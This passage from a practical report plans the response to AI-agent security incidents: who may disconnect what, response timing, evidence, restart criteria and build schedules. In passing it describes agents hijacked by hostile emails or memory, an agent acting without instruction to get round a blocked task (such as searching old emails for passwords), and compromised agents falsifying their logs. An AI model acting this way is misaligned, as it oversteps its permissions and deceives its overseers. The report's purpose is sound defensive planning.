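- a complete log of the agent's actions, with times
- a list of the data it copied, who has seen it, and whether the developer might use it for training
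- every account or password it used, and anything it created or left behind
- an explanation of how the developer stopped the agent and will prevent a repeat

It should also keep its own records, because the developer has an interest in making the incident look small.

NIST has acknowledged that guidance is incomplete. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists future work, including updating NIST's general incident response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

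### Decide who may cut off what

CISA's alert of 30 November gives three pieces of advice on response:

- Write and rehearse playbooks (step-by-step plans) for agent-driven intrusions. They should cover attacks on public-facing systems, compromised identities, misuse of the interfaces between programs, and leaked passwords or keys.
- Name the people who may contain an incident, using actions that managers have approved in advance and staff have tested.
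- Practise collecting evidence quickly.

The FBI launched a related campaign, Countershift, on the same day. All 55 of its field offices will take part until 1 March 2027, alongside CISA and the NSA. The campaign pairs six changes in the threat with six defensive actions (Hale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). The first action is to "defend at machine speed" by making decisions in advance (Faisal, 2026, *FBI Launches 'Countershift'*). Other themes include stolen machine credentials, compromised software updates and operational resilience (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Examining FBI’s New “Countershift” Cyber Resilience Initiative*). For the manufacturer, these might mean knowing how to cancel every key its programs use, undo a bad update and place orders by hand.

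John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations are solid but that very little usually comes of such campaigns. He thinks it would help more to fund towns and cities that can't afford to follow the advice. A small town may need that funding to pay someone to watch the alarms at night, but it can decide at almost no cost who is allowed to disconnect a server.

Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends four preparations for an AI system. The company lists the identities the system uses, including its keys, service accounts and delegation tokens, which let one program act for another. It maps where the system's data comes from and goes, and documents how the system can fail, including how a compromise might pass for normal behaviour. It also draws a decision tree that shows what it can isolate without breaking production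 and what it would cost to do nothing. The manufacturer might turn its own tree into these rules:

| Action | Who may take it without asking | What happens if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the purchasing agent | Anyone on duty in purchasing or IT | A clerk places the orders |
| Disconnect the supplier portal | The IT employee on duty | Suppliers can't use it until the next morning |
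| Disable an administrator's account | The IT employee on duty | The administrator can't work |
| Stop the factory's machines | The plant manager | Production stops |

Each person needs a deputy, because attacks also happen during holidays. IT also needs a separate emergency account. Otherwise the employee on duty could lock everyone out by disabling the wrong administrator's account.

### How long does a response take?

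A response has to be faster than the intrusion, which in the Canadian cases reached administrator access in under three hours. Suppose the manufacturer's staff take 45 minutes to decide whether an alert is real (triage), then an hour to reach a senior manager. The manager takes 90 minutes to decide, and IT needs 30 minutes to act. The whole response takes three hours and 45 minutes, which is too slow.

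| Step | With a manager's decision | With a pre-approved action |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Escalation | 60 minutes | None |
| Decision | 90 minutes | None |
| Action | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 225 minutes | 55 minutes |

The slower response process takes 45 minutes longer than the intrusion. Better detection software wouldn't make it fast enough, because the other steps would take 180 minutes even with instant triage. Pre-approval saves 150 minutes by removing the escalation and decision steps, and a tested procedure saves another 20.

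The comparison favours the defenders because the alarm will go off some time after the attacker chooses a target. With pre-approval, the manufacturer can finish in time if the alarm comes within the first 125 minutes. The 45 minutes also depends on someone being awake to do the triage. Some intrusions take less than three hours, and an attacker may steal useful data before gaining administrator access. A 55-minute response therefore gives the manufacturer a reasonable chance of preventing the worst outcome, but doesn't guarantee it.

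#### The cost of stopping the wrong thing

Fast action also means more mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real after triage, $L$ the loss that immediate action would prevent, and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary shutdown. Acting at once is cheaper on average when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If a successful intrusion would cost the manufacturer €400,000, the thresholds look like this:

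| Action | Cost if unnecessary | Act at once if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the supplier portal overnight | €1,000 | 0.25% |
| Disable the purchasing agent for a day | €2,000 | 0.5% |
| Disconnect the factory from the office network, but keep it running | €5,000 | 1.2% |
| Stop the factory | €100,000 | 20% |

An alert with a 15% chance of being real would justify every action except stopping the factory, so it makes sense to approve some actions in advance and leave others to a manager. It also helps to look for narrower actions. For example, disconnecting the factory from the office network might block the intruder at a twentieth of the cost of stopping production.

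The formula assumes that the whole loss occurs if the organisation waits. If a manager could still stop half the damage two hours later, $L$ would fall to €200,000. The factory's threshold would rise to 33% and the others would roughly double. The decisions about the portal and the agent would still be easy.

Money is a poor measure of harm when a mistaken shutdown could injure someone. A water utility shouldn't let an alert automatically stop its treatment controls unless staff can run the plant by hand. Attackers can also trigger an automatic shutdown on purpose. If 100 commands in an hour always take the portal offline, an attacker can take it offline by running 100 commands. When there is time, a person should check the alert before anything is shut down.

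### Work out what kind of incident it is

*AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposes two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. These categories may help people who write guidance, but they are of limited use in the first hour of an incident, because the second includes both an intruder who uses an AI agent and a company's own agent that malfunctions. Responders need to search the network in the first case and the agent's records in the second.

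The manufacturer could start with three practical questions:

- Did the activity come from the server where the agent normally runs? If it didn't, an intruder may be using a stolen key.
- Did an outsider's text, in an email or in the agent's memory, tell the agent to do what it did? If so, someone probably hijacked it.
- Did something block the agent's task shortly beforehand? If so, and there is no hostile text, the agent may have looked for its own way round the obstacle.

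The answers can be wrong at first. An investigator might find no hostile text because a log is missing. Staff shouldn't wait for certainty before cancelling the agent's credentials, because doing so helps in all three cases. Shutting down only the agent's program wouldn't stop an intruder who has copied its key to another computer.

### Stop the agent and keep the evidence

Staff could disable the purchasing agent in this order:

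1. Make the purchasing system refuse its orders and payments.
2. Cancel its keys and end its open sessions, which may outlast the key or password that started them.
3. Suspend its scheduled tasks, its queued jobs and any rule that starts it, such as one that runs whenever an email arrives.
4. Ask the owners of other agents to cancel any work it delegated to them.
5. Change any other password or key it could have read.
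6. Try a harmless order from its account and check that the purchasing system refuses it.

Blocking orders at the purchasing system comes first because it stops the loss without changing anything inside the agent. Restarting or deleting the agent instead may destroy the best evidence. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that a manipulated context (the text a model can see at a given moment) may exist only briefly and disappear after the incident.

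One paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. An agent incident unfolds over many steps, so investigators need the whole sequence, whereas a report on an ordinary AI system might need only one input and one output. The company's monitoring records of inputs, tool calls, memory and set-up should cover most of the sequence, but investigators also need the model's written reasoning. A company that rents its model should quickly ask the vendor to preserve its own records, because the vendor may replace the model version involved.

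Pustozerova and colleagues add two details that companies could easily overlook. One is the agent's effective autonomy, which may differ from the autonomy its designers intended. The manufacturer's rules might require a person to approve large orders, but if that person approved 200 of them in an hour, the agent was in practice working alone. The other is the identity the agent used for each action. An agent may use its own account for one step and an employee's permissions for the next, and investigators need to know which it used to tell whether it bypassed an access control.

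An attacking agent leaves evidence on ordinary computers. CISA recommends checking in advance that staff can collect files, disk images (complete copies of a disk) and memory captures (copies of a computer's working memory). Turning a computer off usually erases its working memory, so staff should disconnect it from the network and copy the memory before turning it off, unless it is still doing damage.

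SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it found no sign of tampering. One way to prepare is to calculate a digital fingerprint of each record as soon as it is saved and keep the fingerprints on a separate system. If someone later changes a record, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored one. The fingerprints can't show that a record was true when the company saved it, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may falsify its own logs.

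SANS also asks what a company would do if its AI provider refused to process evidence during an incident. A commercial model might misclassify an investigator's request to analyse hostile code as misuse. A company that relies on AI to investigate should therefore have another model ready, or people who can do the work without one.

### Decide when the agent may run again

Staff first have to repair the damage. They have to check every change the purchasing agent has made since the incident began, because stopping the agent doesn't restore a supplier's old bank details. The next steps depend on the cause.

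**After an attack from outside**, the manufacturer should check whether the intruder reached the agent's keys, instructions or memory. If the agent may be affected, it needs new keys and a clean installation. If the intruder had no access to the agent, it may not need to stop.

After a hijacking, the company should remove the hostile text and anything the agent stored because of it. It can restore the agent's memory from a backup made before the hostile message arrived. If the message arrived on Monday, Tuesday's backup may contain false notes that the agent stored because of it. The team should then close the route the message took and send the message to a test copy of the agent several times.

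**After an uninstructed action**, there may be nothing to remove. The team should recreate the obstacle that preceded the action and see what the agent does. Even if it behaves properly in 100 out of 100 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent that meets such an obstacle ten times a month might misbehave again about every three months. The company should therefore make the action impossible instead of relying on a new instruction. For example, it could stop the agent from searching old emails for passwords.

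Johnson reports that the October practices also call for executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks before deciding. A manufacturer doesn't need its chief executive for every purchasing problem, but the head of purchasing shouldn't decide alone while unfilled orders pile up. Someone from security could confirm that the conditions are met. The agent could then spend a week drafting orders for a clerk and another week under a low spending limit before it gets its old permissions back.

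### Tell the people who can act on it

Reporting an incident quickly can protect others. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) notes that many victims don't contact the FBI until the attack is over, which the FBI's Countershift plan aims to change. "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others," the FBI's Brett Leatherman says in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). Organisations need to report just as quickly when an agent acts without instructions. Australia was told about the Medicare breach after an 84-day delay, and the owner of an affected system can't change its passwords or look for missing data until it knows about the breach.

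If a hostile email came from a supplier's real mailbox, the manufacturer should phone the supplier instead of replying, because the attacker may be reading the mailbox. The manufacturer should not wait for a full explanation before calling. The first call can be short, but it should cover what happened, when, which systems were involved and when the next update will come.

Legal duties to report incidents may take effect too late to help, or may not apply. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed other requirements for such systems until December 2027 or later. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise triggers this duty only if it leads to harm. A provider could discover that someone had hijacked its agent and have no duty under Article 73 to report it, if this caused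 no serious harm. The manufacturer only uses its agent, so it may have no duty under that article even if there is harm, though data-protection law could still apply.

The Act also sets a minimum of six months for keeping certain logs. That may be too short if an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory gradually.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company specifically to make it disclose secrets in a detailed incident report. They suggest using standard categories instead of free text in reports that others will see, while the company keeps fuller evidence private. They also cite European aviation, which combines compulsory reporting with protection for the people who report. Their scheme is preliminary, and they leave open which details should be compulsory, but a company can already use it as a list of what to save.

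### Rehearse it

In a 2026 survey of European IT and cybersecurity professionals by ISACA, a professional association for IT security and governance, 71% of organisations had not run an AI incident exercise. Only 3% had mature, formal plans for AI incidents, and 30% had not begun to address them. These percentages may not apply outside Europe, and Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, gives no sample size.

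The remaining 29% may not all be ready for an agent incident either. The exercises cover scenarios such as data exposed through AI systems, AI-assisted phishing and misuse by employees, so a company could have rehearsed its response to a fraudulent phone call without ever practising how to stop an agent. ISACA benefits if companies feel unprepared, because its strategy chief recommended an AI maturity model alongside the findings, and ISACA owns the institute behind that model. But the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh (2026) also writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* that not many organisations have updated their plans for AI.

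An organisation can start cheaply with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. SANS asks whether companies have rehearsed for two or more severe incidents happening in the same week, because the same few people may have to handle all of them.

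The manufacturer could run the following exercise in 90 minutes. The participants are the IT employee on duty, a purchasing clerk, the plant manager and a senior executive. In the scenario, the head of IT is on a flight and can't answer the phone. A facilitator reveals one event at a time without saying which are connected.

| Time in the story | What participants learn | What they must do to pass |
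|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | The supplier portal's account has run 100 commands in an hour | The IT employee disconnects the portal by 18:55 without asking an executive |
| 18:10 | A factory server is also unusually busy | They find that it is running a scheduled backup, and keep the factory running |
| 19:00 | The purchasing agent has changed a supplier's bank details | They block its orders within ten minutes, then cancel its keys, sessions and scheduled tasks |
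| 19:15 | Someone suggests restarting the agent to clear the fault | They refuse, and save its prompts, memory and model version |
| 19:30 | Another supplier says the agent entered its portal last night | They take the details and phone back with what they know by 20:30 |
| Monday, 08:00 | Forty orders are waiting, and purchasing wants the agent back | They keep it off until security has confirmed the repairs, and a clerk places the urgent orders |

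The company passes only if the participants meet all six criteria, because a good average score doesn't help if they forget the scheduled tasks. The exercise includes a busy factory server to catch teams that have learned to shut down everything. Someone should change the details before each repeat, or participants will remember which alarm was false.

Saying "I'd disable the account" is quicker than doing it, so the exercise should end with a timed live test. The employee on duty disables a test copy of the agent, then tries to place an order from its account to check that it is blocked. If this takes 40 minutes instead of ten, a real response would take 85 minutes in total, so the alarm would have to go off in the first 95 minutes for the response to finish within three hours.

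## How long does it take to build this capability?

No published study seems to have measured how long it takes to build security for AI agents. An organisation needs to know its lead time, from deciding to build a capability to having it work in a realistic exercise. Surveys usually measure readiness instead. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers a Check Point report on a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals. In that survey, 64% had AI agents in pilot projects or in production, but only 26% said their architecture was ready for AI or needed only minor changes. Check Point sells security products, and even if its figures are right, they don't show how long the other 74% will need.

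The few durations available cover only small parts of the work. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays*, based on a survey of 200 security and technology chiefs, reports that network and firewall changes delay an AI deployment by eight days on average. NetFoundry sells a way to avoid such changes. Good figures also seem to be missing for setting up a whole security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. The best available estimate therefore comes from similar programmes that had a deadline and were later checked.

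### How similar programmes went

US government agencies have had to improve their logging and adopt "zero trust", in which systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their defences and keep track of their suppliers.

| Programme | Time allowed | What happened | Resemblance to agent security |
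|---|---|---|---|
| US federal logging | 24 months | 3 of 23 agencies finished on time, and 19 had still not proved they had finished after 57 months | Close for logs and alerts, but the agencies are far larger than most companies |
| Zero trust at NASA | 32 months | NASA expected one important task to take about seven years | Close for identities and permissions, but NASA has unusually old systems |
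| DORA | 24 months | 7% of surveyed firms reported full compliance after 37 months | Partial, because DORA also involves many contracts and reports |

#### Federal logging

In August 2021 the White House budget office, OMB, gave agencies two years to reach an advanced level of logging. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that 17 of the 23 agencies had not reached the basic level by the deadline. The same agencies did better with endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual machines for attacks. All 23 had begun to deploy it, and 16 had covered at least 80% of their machines. A central team can buy and install that software, whereas useful logs require changes to many systems.

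Even the three agencies that met the deadline don't prove that two years is enough, because two of them, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, had started before the order, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited its success to working closely with its monitoring-software provider and having a better licence. Eight agencies cited staffing as an obstacle to better logging, according to GAO slides hosted by the National Academies, and one official would have needed to triple the size of the team.

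In May 2026 all 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open. Some agencies may have finished the work, since GAO says only that they hadn't supplied enough evidence. OMB then withdrew the 2021 order. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) conceded that some requirements, such as keeping vast amounts of data with no clear use, had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies. The data had also become expensive to maintain, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Part of the delay therefore came from a poorly chosen target. A company can avoid this problem by first deciding what it needs its logs for.

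The new deadlines are much shorter. They run from CISA's publication of the technical guidance, which Barmettler (2026) dates to 20 August 2026 in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*.

| Deadline | Equipment in a central inventory | Equipment with usable logs | Required monitoring that produces useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | Less than 50% |
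| 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | 50–70% |
| 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | At least 70% |

The December target for alerts has no minimum, so an agency could meet it with very few working alerts. Raising log coverage from 50% to 80% in the next 60 days looks ambitious after the earlier results, although agencies can build on what they already have. Companies can use the same method without the deadlines. CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use its guidance as a benchmark, and Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* notes that two of the appendices work as free self-assessment tools.

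#### Zero trust at NASA

OMB told agencies in January 2022 to complete 19 zero-trust tasks by the end of September 2024. *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), from NASA's Office of Inspector General, lists when NASA expected to finish many of them, although several had no date yet. As of August 2024, NASA had completed endpoint detection and expected to have a full device inventory by the end of that year. But it didn't expect to finish moving its users to phishing-resistant sign-in until early 2029. It also expected to take until the summer of 2028 to abolish the rules that make people change their passwords regularly, even though that was due in January 2023.

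NASA had concentrated on its corporate systems and had not started on those that run its missions. The programme had no dedicated funding, NASA had no central list of its old systems, and the IT office and the mission teams often failed to consult each other. Some equipment is also too old to change safely, and the inspector general gives the example of Voyager 1, launched in 1977. A factory may have a milder version of this problem if its machines depend on software the maker no longer supports.

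Official figures were much more favourable. In September 2024 the federal chief information officer said the 24 largest agencies, including NASA, were "in the high 90 percent range" on the initial zero-trust goals, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of 'zero trust' cyber upgrades*. Such a percentage can be high if plans and easy tasks count towards it, so a manager who hears that agent security is 95% complete should ask which controls work today.

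#### DORA

Financial firms had two years to prepare for DORA, which took effect on 17 January 2025. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, surveyed nearly 500 firms four months before the deadline. More than two thirds considered themselves partially ready, and almost a quarter considered themselves almost ready (*Results of the DORA readiness survey conducted in September 2024*, 2024). In a British survey commissioned by a security company, 43% of 200 security leaders expected to miss the deadline by at least three months (Alsop, *Nearly half of UK financial services institutions will miss DORA deadline*, 2025).

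Financial firms were probably too optimistic about how soon they would comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Half of the 36 firms in Deloitte's *Digital Operational Resilience Act Survey for Financial Services Entities* (2025) expected to comply fully by the end of 2025. In February 2026, only 7% of firms in Deloitte's *DORA European Survey* (2026) reported full compliance. The second survey covered a different group of only 50 firms, which may not be representative, as the method note in Deloitte's *European Survey on DORA* (2026) acknowledges. Deloitte also sells advice on compliance. Still, the choice of firms alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 50% and 7%.

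Progress was uneven. Over 60% of the firms in the 2026 survey rated themselves highly on managing risks and incidents, but only 33% did so on testing and on suppliers. A company that rents its agents' models depends heavily on both. Written policies also improved faster than daily practice. The consultancy EY says that supervisors found a DORA programme at every firm they inspected, but that some firms had adjusted their documents shortly before the inspection.

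In a 2024 trial, about 1,000 firms submitted registers of their technology suppliers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed every quality check, but half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks (European Pensions' *Just 6.5% of DORA dry run registers passed all data quality checks*). Listing a company's AI agents is a similar job, so a company can probably produce a usable list fairly quickly, even if removing the last errors takes much longer.

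### Finding the people

Security posts take months to fill. In a survey by ISACA (2025), 38% of respondents said that hiring for an entry-level role took three to six months, and 39% said the same for more senior roles. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), based on 947 responses, reports that 55% of senior hires take six months or more. SANS sells training, so it benefits when employers train existing staff instead of hiring. Training existing staff may still be good advice, because almost half of ISACA's respondents said that most of their security staff had come from other fields.

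Round-the-clock monitoring needs more people than managers often expect. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one seat that is never empty requires

$$\frac{168}{40} = 4.2 \text{ people}$$

before leave and sickness. If each person is away for 40 working days a year, for holidays, illness and training, they work 1,760 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the seat needs five people. That allows no time for handovers, and only one person is on duty at any moment.

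The seat also isn't fully staffed until the last of the five hires arrives. If each post has a 70% chance of being filled within five months, and the posts fill independently, the chance of filling all five in that time is only 0.7⁵, or 17%. A plan for a new night shift based on the average hiring time can therefore be much riskier than it looks.

The manufacturer probably shouldn't create this seat for itself. It could instead put existing employees on call to carry out actions that managers have approved in advance, provided false alarms don't wake them every night. Small organisations could also share a team. Two security executives quoted by Zurier want the US government to help fund shared monitoring for operators such as water utilities. If ten utilities shared five analysts, each would pay for half a post. But agent toolkits let attackers pursue many targets at once, so the one analyst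 on duty might get urgent alerts from several utilities in the same hour.

### What takes days, months or years

The federal and financial programmes suggest a rough division of the work.

| Time | Work | What usually holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Cut an agent's permissions, limit its spending, turn off agents nobody uses, name who may disconnect a system | Somebody has to make the decision |
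| Months | Give each agent an identity, collect its logs, tune the alerts, hire staff | Other departments, suppliers and job applicants |
| Years | Replace old systems, train specialists | Budgets, production schedules and the time it takes to gain experience |

Training belongs in the last row because six months is too short to develop senior staff. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) classes people as senior after 10 years' experience and as experts after 15. A short course can teach an IT employee to disable an agent safely, but not to investigate a complicated intrusion alone.

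The same task can take much longer in some organisations than in others. A small firm that uses modern cloud software might introduce phishing-resistant sign-in within weeks, while NASA expected to need seven years. Cutting permissions can also be slow. A manufacturer whose old purchasing system offers only "full access" and "no access" can't let its agent place orders without also letting it change bank details. It has to stop using the agent for orders, put a separate check in front of the system or wait for the system to be replaced.

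### A worked schedule

Suppose the manufacturer has 20 agents and wants each to have its own identity, logs and tested alerts. The durations below are invented, and the real ones could differ greatly.

| Task | Length | Begins after | Finished by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the agents | 1 month | The decision | Month 1 |
| Recruit staff | 5 months | The decision | Month 5 |
| Set up identities | 4 months | The list | Month 5 |
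| Collect logs | 3 months | The list | Month 4 |
| Tune alerts | 3 months | Identities, logs and recruitment | Month 8 |
| Run an exercise | 1 month | Tuning | Month 9 |

The lengths add up to 17 months, but the project takes nine because some tasks overlap. If $R$ is the number of months that recruitment takes, the elapsed time is

$$\max(1+4,\; 1+3,\; R) + 3 + 1.$$

With $R = 5$, the total is nine months. If recruitment takes eight months, which is quite possible for senior staff, the total rises to 12. The identities and logs would then be ready long before anyone was there to tune the alerts.

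Nine months is enough only if everything else goes to plan, which it rarely did in the larger programmes. After 57 months, 19 agencies still hadn't proved that they had finished the work on logging, which was meant to take 24 months, although some may have finished earlier. If the manufacturer also took about 2.4 times as long as planned, it would need about 21 months. A company with 20 agents and fairly modern software should do better than a government department, so nine months to two years seems a reasonable range to plan for. A large organisation with many old systems would probably take longer.

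### Which shortcuts help

A shortcut shortens the project only if it speeds up whatever the next task is waiting for.

| Change to the plan | Total if recruitment takes 5 months | Total if recruitment takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 12 months |
| Collect logs in one month instead of three | 9 months | 12 months |
| Recruit a month faster | 9 months | 11 months |
| Recruit and set up identities a month faster | 8 months | 11 months |
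| Replace recruitment with an outside team that is ready in two months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Tune alerts in one month instead of three | 7 months | 10 months |
| Fail the first exercise, then spend two months on fixes and one on a second exercise | 12 months | 15 months |

Buying a faster logging product doesn't make the project finish any earlier. It is an easy mistake to make, because the logs do arrive sooner and the supplier can prove it. Recruiting faster doesn't help in the five-month case either, because the identities take just as long.

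Skipping the exercise makes the schedule look a month shorter, but the company won't know whether its staff can stop an agent until a real incident. It would do better to hold a small exercise in the first month with the tools it already has. This may expose a missing password or an unclear rule early and make the final exercise less likely to fail, though it won't directly shorten the schedule.

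Another useful shortcut is to stop adding agents. Employees usually create agents in "minutes—not months", as James Robinson, security chief at the vendor Netskope, writes in Security Management's *3 Non-Negotiables for CISOs in the Agentic Era* (2026). The manufacturer's team sets up identities for five agents a month, so it needs four months for 20. If other departments add three new agents a month, the backlog shrinks by only two a month:

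$$\frac{20}{5-3} = 10 \text{ months}.$$

The whole project would then take 15 months. A temporary ban on new agents would take little effort to announce and would keep the work on identities to four months. Some departments may ignore the ban or have a good reason to object to it. The manufacturer could allow exceptions for agents that arrive with their own identity and logs, since those don't add to the backlog.

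### Can AI tools and outside providers shorten the work?

AI tools already save security teams time. In the SANS survey, 49% of organisations reported less manual analysis and 48% reported automated workflows, but only 16% had reduced their staff. These figures describe existing teams, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a company can build a new one. AI may well speed up work such as finding agents, connecting log sources and drafting alert rules, but it can't shorten a new hire's notice period or get two departments to agree on who owns an agent.

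It is harder to judge how much time AI could save on tuning. An AI tool could test hundreds of alert rules in an afternoon if the company had good records of normal work, but a company that has just started collecting logs has no such records. If purchasing is always busier at the end of a quarter, the team needs data from at least one quarter-end, or the alerts may go off at every one. Three months of tuning might therefore become two, but one month is probably too optimistic for a first attempt.

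A defensive AI tool may itself be an agent, in which case it needs an identity, limited permissions and logs like any other agent. Someone also has to learn to supervise it. Only 38% of the organisations SANS surveyed gave comprehensive AI security training to all staff or to their security teams, and 36% said AI had created new responsibilities.

The case for using outside providers is stronger because they already employ analysts. In the schedule, using a provider saves three months if recruitment would otherwise take eight. The National Science Foundation's experience supports this, although it is one agency's explanation of its own success. Providers can also test agents by attacking them, which few companies have the skill to do. Robinson recommends hiring a partner for this, but he works for a security vendor, as do most people who give this advice.

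The manufacturer would still have to tell the provider that the purchasing agent should never change bank details, give it the logs, and authorise it to disconnect the supplier portal. Depending on a provider is also a risk, and many firms have not dealt with it. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 39% of firms had no exit strategy for critical providers, and only 12% had tested what would happen if a provider failed. The manufacturer's exercise should therefore include an evening when the provider can't be reached.

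Security executives disagree about how much hiring can achieve. John Strand told Zurier that organisations "need to staff up now", and he expects demand and pay for experienced people to rise sharply over the next few months. Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid Security, says companies can't counter autonomous attacks by hiring alone, and wants public money for defensive automation. Katmor is right that analysts can't approve every response as fast as an agent can attack, however many a company hires, but people still have to set up the automation and decide what it may shut down. If Strand is right about demand, a company that starts recruiting now should plan for the eight-month case, and good providers may also have waiting lists.

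### Are attackers moving too fast for any plan?

In the UK institute's tests, AI models completed the hardest attack eight months after they first completed one on a small, weakly defended network. The manufacturer's schedule takes nine months even if nothing goes wrong. Attackers' capabilities might therefore have changed considerably by the time a plan made in December 2026 is complete.

This is a serious objection to plans that rely on how today's attackers behave. An alarm for 100 commands in an hour is useful while attackers' toolkits run that many, but may need replacing if they start to run fewer. The objection is weaker against limits on access. If the purchasing agent has no permission to change bank details, a more convincing email won't give it that permission. Better attackers may find a way round the limit, such as a flaw in the purchasing system, but that takes more work and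 gives them more chances to make a mistake.

The requirements will also keep changing after the first version is finished. CISA has to review its logging guidance at least once a year, and after each update agencies have 60 days to return to the intermediate level and 120 days to return to the advanced one. The manufacturer should likewise reserve some staff time for maintenance instead of assigning everyone to a new project in month ten.

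The manufacturer can also depend less on the finishing date by doing the most important work first. In the first week it can remove the agent's access to bank details, set a daily spending limit and name the people who may disconnect the portal. Once it has the list of agents, it can set up identities and logs for the few that handle money or confidential data, and leave the one that books meeting rooms until last. If four of the 20 agents are risky and the team can set up five a month, those four could have their own identities by the end of the second month.

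## What does it cost to build late, or too early?

A company whose own security work is unfinished may not be able to get a specialist's help when it finds an intruder. On 29 October 2026 several companies, including a cryptocurrency company and an American firm facing a ransom demand, called Sygnia, an Israeli incident response firm, which had nobody left to send. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said it turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June.

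Building early also costs money, and the waste is harder to see because nothing dramatic happens.

### The shortage of responders

Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, including Sygnia, for Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases in October, and many put them between 30% and 100%. The firms didn't all count the same thing, and some compared October with October 2025 while others compared it with the rest of 2026.

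| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Tripled |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% |
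| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

Not every call means a breach, because a worried customer may call about a flaw that nobody has exploited. Rapid7's figures also suggest that much of the growth was in minor intrusions. Some coverage left out this detail. For example, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) opens by saying that breaches have doubled, although its subheading mentions that not all the firms agree.

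The shortage may be due as much to harder cases as to more cases. Sophos saw no increase in incidents but billed 23% more hours. Sabin (2026) reports in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that investigations one consultant could once handle at Palo Alto Networks now need teams of five to 20. A firm with 100 consultants could handle 100 cases at once if each needed one person, but only 20 if each needed five, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Palo Alto's subcontractors were also fully booked.

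Executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll told NBC News that some organisations had asked for emergency help and not received it. According to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026), NBC gave no count, and the reports don't show that AI explains the overall workload. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant compared the situation to a house fire in which one fire station after another says it can't come, according to Le Fil IA's *Submergées par les cyberattaques, les pontes de la cybersécurité refusent des clients* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the story.

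#### Who profits from reporting a shortage

In the same summary, CrowdStrike advises companies to buy a retainer, a contract signed in advance for emergency help, which CrowdStrike itself sells. Response work also earns security providers a higher margin than routine monitoring, according to an analyst in MSSP Alert's *AI is speeding up cyberattacks and MSSPs need to adapt*. But Sophos and Huntress would also profit from alarm, and reported no increase. The shortage was probably real, though nobody has measured its size.

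A retainer may not solve the problem. The insurance broker Marsh said in November that retainer clients may get priority, but that a place on an insurer's panel (its list of approved response firms) reserves no capacity (EconoTimes). *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) examines insurers' traditional choice to pay for outside responders instead of subsidising a policyholder's own team. A company that relies on its policy for emergency help should therefore ask the response firm whether it promises to start within a fixed number of hours or only to do its best.

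Sabin writes that some defenders expect the pressure to last 12 to 18 months. A company that starts a nine-month project now may need outside help for much of that time.

### Losses and insurance

No published figures seem to show how much more the late builders lost that autumn. Longer-term data shows that losses were growing well before agent toolkits spread. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, reports that median annual losses from cyber incidents grew roughly 15-fold over 15 years, or about 20% a year.

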